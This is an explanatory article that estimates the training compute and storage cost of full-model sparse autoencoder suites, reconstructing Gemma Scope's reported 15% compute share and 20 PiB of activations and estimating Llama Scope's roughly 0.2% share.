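# The compute and storage cost of sparse dictionaries for every layer of a language model

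## What is counted, and how

A sparse dictionary is a set of learned directions that researchers use to split a language model's internal numbers into parts that a person can try to interpret. Each dictionary covers one point inside the model. Covering the whole model takes at least one dictionary per layer, and usually several, so a full-model suite can contain hundreds of small networks. A suite requires arithmetic to train and disk space to store. The arithmetic is usually given as a share of what was used to train the language model. Google DeepMind put this share at about 15% for Gemma Scope, one of its suites. Multiplying a few quantities by hand is enough to work out such a figure.

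### Activations, sites and dictionaries

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token from the first layer to the last. The length of this vector, typically a few thousand numbers, is the model's width, d.

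An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at a given point in a layer, called a site. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses three sites in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after the MLP. The vectors at the last two sites have length d. The attention vector concatenates the outputs of all the heads, so its length is the number of heads times the size of each head's output, which may differ from d. The formulas below use d for every site, so an exact count requires substituting the true length at the attention site.

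Single numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. There is fair evidence, though, that an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn the stock. It has one hidden layer. For an activation x it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns the d numbers of x into M numbers, where M is the dictionary size and is usually many times larger than d (M/d is called the expansion factor). The function σ then sets nearly all of them to zero. Two common versions of σ are TopK, which keeps only the k largest numbers, and JumpReLU, which keeps those above a learned threshold. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero numbers. Training adjusts the two matrices so that x̂ is close to x while few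 numbers are nonzero.

Each of the M units is a latent, with an encoder direction (its row of W_enc) and a decoder direction (its column of W_dec). The sparsity setting is the target number of latents active per token. Nobody knows the best value in advance, so suites often include several dictionaries for the same site that differ only in sparsity setting, which adds greatly to the cost. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs if those that differ only in sparsity setting are counted as one, and more than 2,000 in total. A transcoder has the same two matrices but predicts the output of an MLP block from its input. It costs the same as an SAE when the MLP's input and output vectors have the same length.

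Circuit analysis needs dictionaries for every layer because it traces how latents in early layers activate latents in later ones, up to the predicted word. A single dictionary can show that a concept is present in a middle layer, but not how it got there. Dictionaries trained only on the residual stream can't show whether a change between two layers came from attention or from the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues call a comprehensive suite essential for this kind of work, and observe that earlier studies of modern models had mostly stayed with the residual stream at a single layer. They say the expense of training a full set holds back research outside industry.

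### Counting arithmetic

The encoder and decoder matrices each have d × M entries, so a dictionary has about 2dM parameters. The biases and thresholds add a few numbers per latent, which is negligible compared with the 2d in its encoder and decoder directions.

Arithmetic is counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. When a network multiplies a vector by a matrix, it uses each entry of the matrix in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces the output, takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on each matrix's entries, so that the optimizer can update them, and on the matrix's input, so that the calculation can continue to earlier matrices. Each of these two computations takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter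 per token in total. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, derives this total matrix by matrix.

Pretraining a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with N parameters takes about 6N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. This formula leaves out the step in which attention compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as texts get longer. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, that step takes T/(8d) times as much compute as the rest for texts of T tokens in a model of width d. At a width of 8,000, it would equal the rest when texts reached about 64,000 tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs using the formula, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations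 for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the same formula as an approximation for some large dense language models, though developers may choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%. The formula is still in ordinary use, for example in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which applies it to dense Qwen3 models. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N must be the number of active parameters.

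By the same rule, training a dictionary takes 6 × 2dM = 12dM operations per token. This figure is slightly high for some dictionaries and very high for others. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) counts 10dM for a plain linear autoencoder, because nothing trainable comes before the encoder and the gradient with respect to the encoder's input is not needed. Epoch AI makes the general point that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, except in a network's first layer, where the two take the same amount. Many SAEs, however, subtract a trainable bias from x before encoding it. A straightforward program then computes that gradient, which brings the count back to 12dM, so either figure can be right, depending on the code.

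Sparsity makes a larger difference, because almost all of f(x) is zero and multiplying by zero is wasted work. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes special routines, written at OpenAI, that skip the zeros. The encoder's forward pass has to stay dense, because the program must compute all M latents to find the largest. That leaves 2dM out of 12dM, so the paper gives a theoretical saving of up to six times. Some training methods increase the compute. The Gated SAE, from *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), runs the decoder twice per step, which adds 50%. An extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive latents that have stopped activating adds about 10%. The 12dM figure treats dictionary and language model alike, so it is the one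 to use for comparing suites, though a team with good sparse routines may have used several times less compute.

Training the dictionaries also requires activations, which come from running the language model. The model's parameters stay fixed, so this takes only a forward pass, at 2N operations per token. One run yields the activations at every site of every layer, and these can be reused to train dictionaries of different sizes, sparsity settings and designs. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) also describes this saving.

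Running the language model to collect activations accounts for most of the computing time when training a single dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that, on Mistral-7B, the model's forward pass to collect layer 8 activations took longer than the dictionary's forward and backward passes combined. This result does not apply to a full suite, because hundreds of dictionaries share one run of the model.

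### Counting bytes

Stored activations take up

tokens × vector length × bytes per number × layers × sites.

Dictionary size and sparsity setting do not appear, since all dictionaries at a site can train on the same file. Lieberum and colleagues kept every number in 32 bits, which is 4 bytes, and report that 8 billion tokens at one site of one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 TiB. The rule agrees: with a width of 3,584 it gives 115 trillion bytes, or 104 TiB. (A TiB, or tebibyte, is 10% more than a terabyte, and a PiB about 13% more than a petabyte. Sources use both.)

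Activations take far more storage than the text they come from. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a suite of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, gives 2 bytes for a token of text and about 8,000 bytes for its activation at a single site, a 4,096-fold increase. Teams can avoid storing activations by generating them during training and discarding them after use. They can also reduce storage by training on the same activations repeatedly, which cut it by a factor of 8 to 64 in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations so that they could retrain dictionaries at will. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

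The finished dictionaries are small by comparison. Each takes 2dM × bytes per number. Using several sparsity settings does multiply this storage, because each setting has its own set of weights.

### The compute ratio

The compute ratio, R, is the FLOPs spent training a suite divided by the FLOPs spent pretraining the model. Let P be the parameters of the suite with one dictionary per layer and site, S the number of sparsity settings, t the tokens on which each dictionary trains, and T the tokens on which the model trained. Then

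R = (S × 6 × P × t) / (6 × N × T) = S × (P/N) × (t/T).

The sixes cancel, leaving the parameter ratio P/N times the token ratio t/T times the number of sparsity settings. A suite can have several times as many parameters as its model and still take relatively little compute to train, provided the dictionaries train on a small enough share of the tokens. The model's width and depth affect the result only through P/N. If a suite mixes dictionary sizes with different token budgets, each size gets its own term and the terms are added.

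R excludes the compute used to generate the activations. Generating them in one run shared by all the dictionaries takes 2N × t FLOPs, which is a third of the token ratio when divided by 6N × T. This exceeds the compute for training the dictionaries only if they have fewer than N/3 parameters in total. A single dictionary usually has far fewer than that, while a full suite usually has more.

In an invented example, a model with 1 billion parameters, 20 layers and a width of 2,000 is pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. A team wants dictionaries of 16,000 latents at three sites in every layer, in five sparsity settings, each trained on 2 billion tokens. One dictionary has 2 × 2,000 × 16,000 = 64 million parameters, and training it takes 6 × 64 million = 384 million FLOPs per token.

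| | One dictionary | 60 dictionaries (every layer and site) | 300 dictionaries (five sparsity settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 64 million | 3.84 billion | 19.2 billion |
| Training compute, FLOPs | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.0064% | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| One run of the model for activations, FLOPs | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Stored activations, 32-bit | 16 TB | 960 TB | 960 TB |
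| Finished weights, 32-bit | 0.26 GB | 15 GB | 77 GB |

The identity gives the same answer faster, as the product of a parameter ratio of 3.84, a token ratio of 0.001 and five settings, which is 1.9%. Counting 10dM instead of 12dM would lower this to 1.6%, and ideal sparse routines would lower it to about 0.3%.

Running the model once takes five times as much compute as training one dictionary, but less than 2% of the compute for training all 300. If the team neither stored the activations nor shared them between dictionaries, it would have to run the model again for each dictionary. The 300 runs would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is a tenth of the compute for pretraining and five times the compute for training the dictionaries. The 2 billion tokens take up 4 gigabytes as text and nearly a petabyte as activations.

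### What published totals leave out

R covers only the runs that produced the finished dictionaries, but projects use more compute than that. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that their preliminary experiments used twice as much compute as the work in the paper, which makes the true total three times the reported one. Such disclosure is unusual, though the conference's checklist included a question about whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more compute than the reported experiments. Much of the extra compute goes to searching for good training settings. For one baseline on the small model GPT-2, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five strengths of sparsity penalty, and a full grid of those settings would take 20 runs. Tripling the compute would raise the figure for the invented suite from 1.9% to almost 6%.

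Evaluating one dictionary takes little compute, but the total adds up over a suite. Lieberum and colleagues computed their quality measures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 million tokens, whereas training used billions. Evaluating 2,000 dictionaries this way takes about 4 billion tokens, each of which must pass through the language model at least once.

Labelling the latents, usually by having another language model describe what each one responds to, can take much more compute, because the work grows with the number of latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could call the compute for their interpretability experiments negligible because people rated 342 features by hand. The invented suite has 960,000 latents in a single sparsity setting. If a labelling model of 10 billion parameters processed 5,000 tokens for each, labelling would take about 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about two fifths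 of the compute used to train all 300 dictionaries. These assumptions are rough and the estimate changes in proportion to them, but a total that doesn't mention labelling may leave out a good part of the work. Scoring the labels takes further compute. Gao and colleagues found one such measure so expensive with GPT-4 that they used a cruder, cheaper method of explanation instead.

Figures for the language model's training compute have the same gaps. The European Commission lets developers exclude evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments, and the 6N rule covers only the final run. Dividing the compute for a suite's final runs by the compute for the model's final run is at least consistent, but using the compute for the suite's whole project instead would overstate the ratio.

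### From FLOPs to chip-hours and money

A FLOP count does not say how long the chips were busy. The link between the two is

FLOPs = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization,

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, so two runs with identical FLOPs can differ threefold in chip-hours. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents, with a batch of 4,096 activations taking 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that pace 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours.

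This pace is hard to sustain because training a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B requires reading about 1.3 gigabytes from disk every second. SAEs are so shallow that their training steps finish quickly and the chips sit idle until more data arrives. *Llama Scope* identifies data loading as the main bottleneck. This is why Rajamanoharan and colleagues could add 50% to the arithmetic of each step with a much smaller increase in training time. Likewise, cutting the arithmetic reduces training time by a smaller proportion. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), on sparse language models, reports its results in both sparse and dense FLOPs because current software often fails to turn skipped multiplications into a matching speedup.

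Number format affects chip time as well. The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, but on current hardware, halving the bits from 16 to 8 typically doubles the peak speed. A suite trained in 32 bits, as Gemma Scope was, can therefore take a larger share of its model's chip-hours than of its FLOPs. Financial cost tracks FLOPs even less closely, because chips differ in price and storing a petabyte of activations costs money for as long as it stays on disk but adds no FLOPs.

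## Gemma Scope and the 15% figure

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 and has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 models. The documentation for the original suite is unusually thorough. It includes a table of the trained dictionaries, with their sizes, layers, sites and token counts, and two overall totals for the compute. The table is detailed enough to recalculate those totals from the individual dictionaries and to see what makes up the 15%.

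### What the suite contains

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on every layer of the two smaller models and on three layers of the largest. They also trained a few on the instruction-tuned 9B model, which Google trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

| Model | Layers and sites | Latents per dictionary | Training tokens | Dictionaries, one sparsity setting |
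|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B (26 layers) | Every layer, three sites | 16,384 | 4 billion | 78 |
| | Every layer, three sites | 65,536 | 8 billion | 78 |
| | Every layer, transcoders | 16,384 | 4 billion | 26 |
| | Layer 12, residual stream | Four sizes, 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion | 4 |
| | Layers 5, 12 and 19, residual stream | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 3 |
| 9B (42 layers) | Every layer, three sites | 16,384 | 4 billion | 126 |
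| | Every layer, three sites | 131,072 | 8 billion | 126 |
| | Layer 20, residual stream | Four sizes, 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion | 4 |
| | Layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 3 |
| 27B (46 layers) | Layers 10, 22 and 34, residual stream | 131,072 | 8 billion | 3 |
| 9B instruction-tuned | Layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 16,384 | 4 billion | 3 |
| | Layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 131,072 | 8 billion | 3 |

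The dictionaries that cover every layer and site add up to 408, which fits the "more than 400" in the main release. They hold 25 million latents in total. Adding the six dictionaries with a million latents each brings that to 31 million, which fits the reported figure of more than 30 million. The whole table adds up to 457 dictionaries. At five sparsity settings each, that makes nearly 2,300, which fits the reported "over 2,000".

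A dictionary that uses few latents per token is easier to read but rebuilds the activation less faithfully, and Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on how to measure a dictionary's quality. They therefore released dictionaries at a range of sparsity settings and left the choice to users. For the MLP output at layer 28 of the 9B model, the average number of active latents runs from 15 to 425.

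The series of dictionary sizes at one middle layer of each model has a narrower purpose, which is to let researchers study how latents split. A latent in a small dictionary often splits into several more specialised ones in a larger dictionary, and studying this requires dictionaries of many sizes trained on the same data.

### Two totals that agree

In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for Gemma Scope at about 15% of what Google used to train Gemma 2 9B. In the technical report, they put the same amount at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

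Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists 9.24 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens for the 9B model. By the 6N rule, training took 6 × 9.24 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² = 4.44 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²². *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) uses the same rule to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3, from 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. So the suite took about 21% of GPT-3's compute. Gemma 2 9B has a nineteenth of GPT-3's parameters but used 40% more compute because Google trained it on 27 times as many tokens.

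The agreement suggests that the team probably included embeddings in the parameter count, N. About 0.92 billion of the 9B model's parameters are embeddings, a table with one vector for each of the 256,128 tokens in its vocabulary. Some papers leave embeddings out of N, but doing so here would put 15% of the model's compute at only 19% of GPT-3's, which contradicts "over 20%". Counting them is also the better choice for this model, because Gemma 2 uses the same table at the end of the network to score every possible next token, so those parameters take part in the arithmetic.

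### Rebuilding the total

The largest part of the suite is the set of 131,072-latent dictionaries on the 9B model. The residual stream and the MLP output have length 3,584, and the attention site has length 4,096 (16 heads of 256 numbers each). The three sites of one layer therefore come to 11,264 numbers. With one dictionary per site across 42 layers, the parameters are

2 × 11,264 × 131,072 × 42 = 124 billion,

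which is 13.4 times as many as the model has. Each dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens and the model on 8 trillion, so the token ratio is one thousandth. Multiplying the two gives a compute ratio of 1.34% for a single sparsity setting.

Repeating this calculation for the rest of the table gives 2.7% for the whole suite at one sparsity setting. Using five settings throughout would bring the total to 13.5%, or 19% of GPT-3's compute. Both figures are slightly below the reported totals.

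The released files account for the gap. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-mlp*, one of the suite's collections on Hugging Face, contains six versions of the 131,072-latent dictionary at layer 28. The residual-stream collection, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, also has six at layer 36. In *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att*, the layer 9 files take up 28.5 GB, which is what six dictionaries of 131,072 latents and five of 16,384 should occupy at 32 bits. The smaller model's files follow the five-setting pattern, with five versions of the 65,536-latent dictionary at layer 16 in *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*.

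The compute estimates below use six settings for the 131,072-latent dictionaries on the 9B model and five for everything else. Each percentage is a share of Gemma 2 9B's pretraining compute, calculated with the 12dM rule.

| Part of the suite | One setting | Settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 131,072 latents, every layer and site | 1.34% | 6 | 8.1% |
| 9B, million-latent | 0.49% | 5 | 2.4% |
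| 2B, million-latent | 0.31% | 5 | 1.6% |
| 2B, 65,536 latents, every layer and site | 0.25% | 5 | 1.2% |
| Middle-layer size series, both models | 0.12% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 9B, 16,384 latents, every layer and site | 0.08% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 27B and instruction-tuned 9B | 0.07% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 2B, 16,384 latents, with transcoders | 0.04% | 5 | 0.2% |
| Whole suite | 2.7% | | 14.9% |

The result is 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 14.9% of the 9B model's compute and 21% of GPT-3's. So close a match may be partly luck, because this estimate uses the files of a few layers to represent all of them, and Google changed the collections after release. It removed dictionaries trained at a different learning rate from the rest and added sparsity settings for the residual stream, which brought the layer 20 files to eight versions of the 131,072-latent dictionary. Still, an extra setting at a few layers changes the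 total by only a fraction of a percentage point.

If the reconstruction is right, the 15% covers the final training runs and almost nothing else. Lieberum and colleagues mention sweeping one training setting across multiple layers and sites before choosing its value. The 15% doesn't seem large enough to include that sweep, or much failed or repeated training.

### What the money went on

Training a single 131,072-latent dictionary at every layer of the 9B model, on the residual stream only, would have taken 0.43% of pretraining compute. Adding the attention and MLP sites raises this to 1.34%, and training six sparsity settings raises it to 8.1%. These dictionaries account for more than half of the suite's total compute, and five sixths of their share went to training extra versions that differ only in sparsity.

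The million-latent dictionaries are the other large item, accounting for 27% of the total compute even though they cover only six sites in the two models. Each one has eight times as many latents as a 131,072-latent dictionary and trained for twice as long, so it took 16 times as much compute at the same site. On the 9B model, one million-latent dictionary took about twice as much compute as a full set of 126 dictionaries with 16,384 latents each.

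A group that wanted only circuit analysis on the 9B model could therefore have trained just the 131,072-latent dictionaries, at one sparsity setting for every layer and site, with about an eleventh of the suite's compute. But it would have had to guess the right sparsity in advance.

The Gemma Scope team trained dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model at only three layers, to find out whether those from the original model would work instead. They replaced the instruction-tuned model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On the model's own responses, the original model's dictionaries did almost as little damage as those trained specifically for the instruction-tuned one. They looked somewhat worse on a second measure, the share of the activations' variance that they failed to reproduce. Lieberum and colleagues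 suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds a few new ones that matter less for prediction. Training a second full set of 131,072-latent dictionaries would have added another 8% to the compute.

### Checking the formula against the clock

The reconstruction depends on the 12dM rule, and the reported speed of training offers an independent check. A batch of 4,096 activations at a site of length 3,584, with a dictionary of 131,072 latents, should take

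12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 4,096 = 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs.

Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 trillion operations per second per chip. Eight chips at peak speed would finish the batch in 23.5 milliseconds. The real step took 45 milliseconds, so utilization was 52%, compared with the 50.8% the team reported. The alternative count of 10dM would give 43%, which is too low.

The 12dM count fits better because the team subtracted a trainable bias from each activation before encoding it. The transcoders had no such bias, so the lower count would be right for them, but they are too small a part of the suite to affect the total.

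The check also suggests that Gemma Scope was only partly trained in 32 bits. Google Cloud lists the chip's peak speed for a 16-bit format. Multiplying at full 32-bit precision on this kind of chip takes several passes, so training that way could not reach half of that peak. The program most likely stored its numbers in 32 bits and multiplied them in 16, in which case the extra precision mainly increased memory and disk use.

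At 50.8% utilization, the whole suite would take about 290,000 TPUv3 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 12 days. This figure is a TPUv3 equivalent, since the team trained some of the widest dictionaries on newer chips.

### Which model to divide by

The 15% figure divides the compute used for dictionaries on three models by the training compute of one. It fairly conveys the scale of the project, but it isn't the compute ratio for any single model, and the ratios for the two main models are very different.

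The dictionaries for the original 9B model took about 11% of that model's pretraining compute. Those for the 2B model took 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs, which is only 3% of the 9B model's pretraining compute but 46% of the 2B model's own. The 2B model has 2.61 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, for 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs. Even without the million-latent dictionaries and the middle-layer series, the dictionaries' share of that compute is 20%. The share is higher for the 2B model mainly because it saw only a quarter as many tokens in pretraining as the 9B model, while both models' dictionaries trained on similar numbers of tokens.

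The announcement also excludes "compute for generating distillation labels" from the 9B model's training cost. Distillation is a way of training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, a model reads some text, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and gets a score based only on the token that really did come next. In distillation the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities. The student minimises

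−Σ P_teacher(x) log P_student(x),

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. If the text so far is "She poured a cup of", the real next word might be "tea", but the teacher's probabilities also indicate that "coffee" was nearly as likely and "gravel" was not. The student learns more from each token as a result. In a test that *Gemma 2* describes, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained in the ordinary way and 67.7 when it learned from a 7B teacher.

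The teacher's probabilities are the labels, and producing them means running the teacher on the student's training text. Google's *Gemma explained* identifies the 27B model as the teacher for both smaller ones. Running it takes only a forward pass, but it has three times as many parameters as the 9B student. Over 8 trillion tokens that comes to

2 × 27.2 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² = 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs,

almost exactly as much as training the student. Including the labels would double the denominator and bring the headline figure down to 7.5%. For the 2B model the labels took about three and a half times as much compute as the training itself.

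| Dictionaries counted | Share of pretraining, labels excluded | Share of pretraining, labels included |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite, against the 9B model | 15% | 7.5% |
| 9B dictionaries, against the 9B model | 11% | 6% |
| 2B dictionaries, against the 2B model | 46% | 10% |

These figures assume that Google ran the teacher once on every training token. They leave out the 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of the teacher's own pretraining, which is reasonable because Google also released the 27B model as a product. Excluding the compute used to produce the teacher's labels raises Gemma Scope's percentage, so nobody can accuse the team of choosing a denominator that makes the figure look small. It also makes comparison with other suites easier, since most of them cover models trained without a teacher. Including the labels is better for estimating what share of a developer's actual compute such a suite would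 take.

The ratio also depends on how long Google trained these models. *Gemma 2* reports that the 2B and 9B models saw more than 50 times the number of tokens that would give the best performance for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers do this because a small model takes little compute to run, and the extra training makes it better. The extra training also makes the compute for any suite of dictionaries a smaller fraction of the model's pretraining compute. If Google had trained the 9B model on a fiftieth of the tokens, the same suite would have taken more than seven times the model's pretraining compute.

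### Twenty pebibytes

The finished dictionaries are easy to store. The suite has 224 billion parameters if you count one sparsity setting, which matches the "hundreds of billions" in the announcement, and about 1.2 trillion if you count them all. At 32 bits per parameter, the full set takes up about 5 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues found that running the dictionaries and the model in a 16-bit format made a negligible difference to quality, so users could halve the storage.

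The activations took up about 4,500 times as much space. For 8 billion tokens, the residual stream and the MLP output at one layer of the 9B model each fill 104 TiB, and the longer attention vectors fill 119 TiB. Together they fill 13.4 PiB across all 42 layers. The 2B model adds 4.9 PiB, for a total of 18.4 PiB. The team reports about 17 PiB for the same activations. The difference seems to come from rounding, since using an even 100 TiB per site for the 9B model and scaling that down by width for the 2B model gives 17.2 PiB.

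The reported total is about 20 PiB. The million-latent dictionaries needed another 8 billion tokens at six layers, which takes 0.5 PiB. The 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B model together add 0.7 PiB, bringing the running total to 19.6 PiB. The team also kept what it calls a generous buffer of additional tokens.

Storing the activations in 16 bits would have halved all of this. The team tested 16-bit numbers only for running trained dictionaries, and lists the effect of lower precision on training as an open problem.

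Reading the stored activations fast enough was also a problem. Six 131,072-latent dictionaries training side by side at the same site would need nearly 8 gigabytes per second. Small dictionaries need data even faster, since their training steps involve less arithmetic and finish sooner. The team placed servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server read its own slice of the data and held several batches in memory, and all the jobs for that site drew from the same servers. A job that fell behind could request the batches it had missed, and the servers would go through the data again. Different dictionaries therefore did not always train on the same data in the same order, which the team considered a minor drawback compared with the benefit of reading the disks roughly once instead of six times.

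### Was it cheaper to store or to regenerate?

Lieberum and colleagues claim that 10 to 100 days of storage is typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model once more. They don't show their calculation, and it is hard to reproduce.

Running the 9B model on 8 billion tokens takes 2 × 9.24 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 670 TPUv3 chip-hours at 50% utilization. If a chip-hour costs $2 and a terabyte of disk costs $20 a month, round numbers close to public cloud list prices, the run costs about $1,300. Storing the activations of a single site at one layer costs about $760 for ten days and $7,600 for a hundred. Storage is therefore somewhat cheaper than the run over ten days and nearly six times as expensive over a hundred, but it is not ten times cheaper in either case.

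Storage looks much worse when the comparison covers all 126 sites. They can share a single run, which still costs about $1,300, while ten days of storage costs about $100,000.

Google's own costs could be very different from these prices. The claim holds for one site over ten days if a terabyte-month costs Google less than about 1.7 chip-hours, which is plausible for a company that owns its disks. Over a hundred days, the limit is a tenth of that. Utilization may also be lower than 50% when the model runs while writing out so much data. The Gemma Scope paper says that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. But the claim can't be a general rule, and it fails badly if one run serves every site.

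A better reason to store the activations is that the team would otherwise have had to regenerate them many times. A separate run of the model for each of the roughly 2,400 dictionaries would have taken 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, which is 46% of the 9B model's pretraining compute and three times the compute used to train the dictionaries. Stopping each run at the layer it needed, on average about halfway up the model, would have reduced this to about 21% of pretraining compute. One shared run per model takes about 0.2%. At the prices above, the separate runs would have cost $0.8 million with early stopping and $1.9 million without it. Holding 20 PiB costs $450,000 a month, so storage is cheaper than separate runs with early stopping if the project finishes within about two months, and cheaper than runs without it if the project finishes within about four.

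As a middle course, the program could generate activations for one site, use them to train dictionaries at all the sparsity settings at once, and then discard them. With early stopping, the cost of running the model would then fall to about 4% of the cost of pretraining, or some $150,000. The same amount would pay for only ten days of storage for the full 20 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues partly agree, saying that generating activations during training becomes the better option when disk space is limited, when the disks are too slow, or when the team knows every training setting in advance.

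The team couldn't meet the last condition. A shared stream of activations is useful only if all the dictionaries that need it are ready to train at the same time, but the team wanted to vary sparsity separately from its other settings and to retrain whenever it chose.

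## Llama Scope and training without stored activations

Few university groups have 20 PiB of disk space to store activations. In October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a suite of dictionaries for every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The group generated activations as needed during training and then discarded them.

Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries. Each of the model's 32 layers has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, plus a transcoder for the MLP block. Each of these four comes in two sizes, 32,768 latents (32K) and 131,072 latents (128K). All the dictionaries use the same sparsity setting of 50 active latents per token.

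The model's width is 4,096, so a 32K dictionary has 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 = 268 million parameters and a 128K dictionary has 1.07 billion. A 32K dictionary in *llama_scope_lxr_8x*, suchitg's re-upload to Hugging Face, takes up 537 MB, which matches this count at 2 bytes per parameter. With 128 dictionaries of each size, the suite has 172 billion parameters, 21 times as many as the model. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 344 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk.

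Researchers still use Llama Scope. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) includes Llama 3.1 8B because dictionaries for it are public, though the researchers had to train their own for the embedding layer, which comes before the first of the 32 layers.

### A fifth of a percent

The Llama Scope paper doesn't give the suite's compute as a share of pretraining. Calculating that share requires the number of tokens each dictionary was trained on. A script for replicating the suite in *Language Model SAEs*, the repository of Fudan's OpenMOSS group, sets 800 million tokens for a 32K dictionary and 1.6 billion for a 128K one. The script isn't a log of the original runs, and according to the repository, its examples are out of date. But the script's learning rate and sparsity setting match the paper, so the token counts are probably right too.

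The other uncertain number is how many tokens the 8B model was pretrained on. The compute that Erben and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 15.6 trillion tokens for that model. If we assume 15 trillion for the 8B model, its pretraining took 6 × 8.03 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The remaining figures follow from the 12dM rule.

| | 32K dictionaries | 128K dictionaries | Whole suite |
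|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Parameters | 34 billion | 137 billion | 172 billion |
| Tokens per dictionary | 0.8 billion | 1.6 billion | |
| Training compute, FLOPs | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.023% | 0.183% | 0.205% |

Training all 256 dictionaries on a billion tokens each takes 0.14% of pretraining compute, so the estimate is easy to correct if the script's token counts are wrong.

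### Why the share is so small

Llama Scope's share of compute is small partly because Meta trained a small model for a very long time. Llama 3.1 8B saw about 1,900 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 saw 1.7. At GPT-3's ratio, Meta would have pretrained on only 14 billion tokens, and training the same suite would have taken more than twice as much compute as pretraining the model. Some developers use an even higher ratio than Meta. SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter model described in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. At that ratio, Llama Scope's share would fall to 0.1%.

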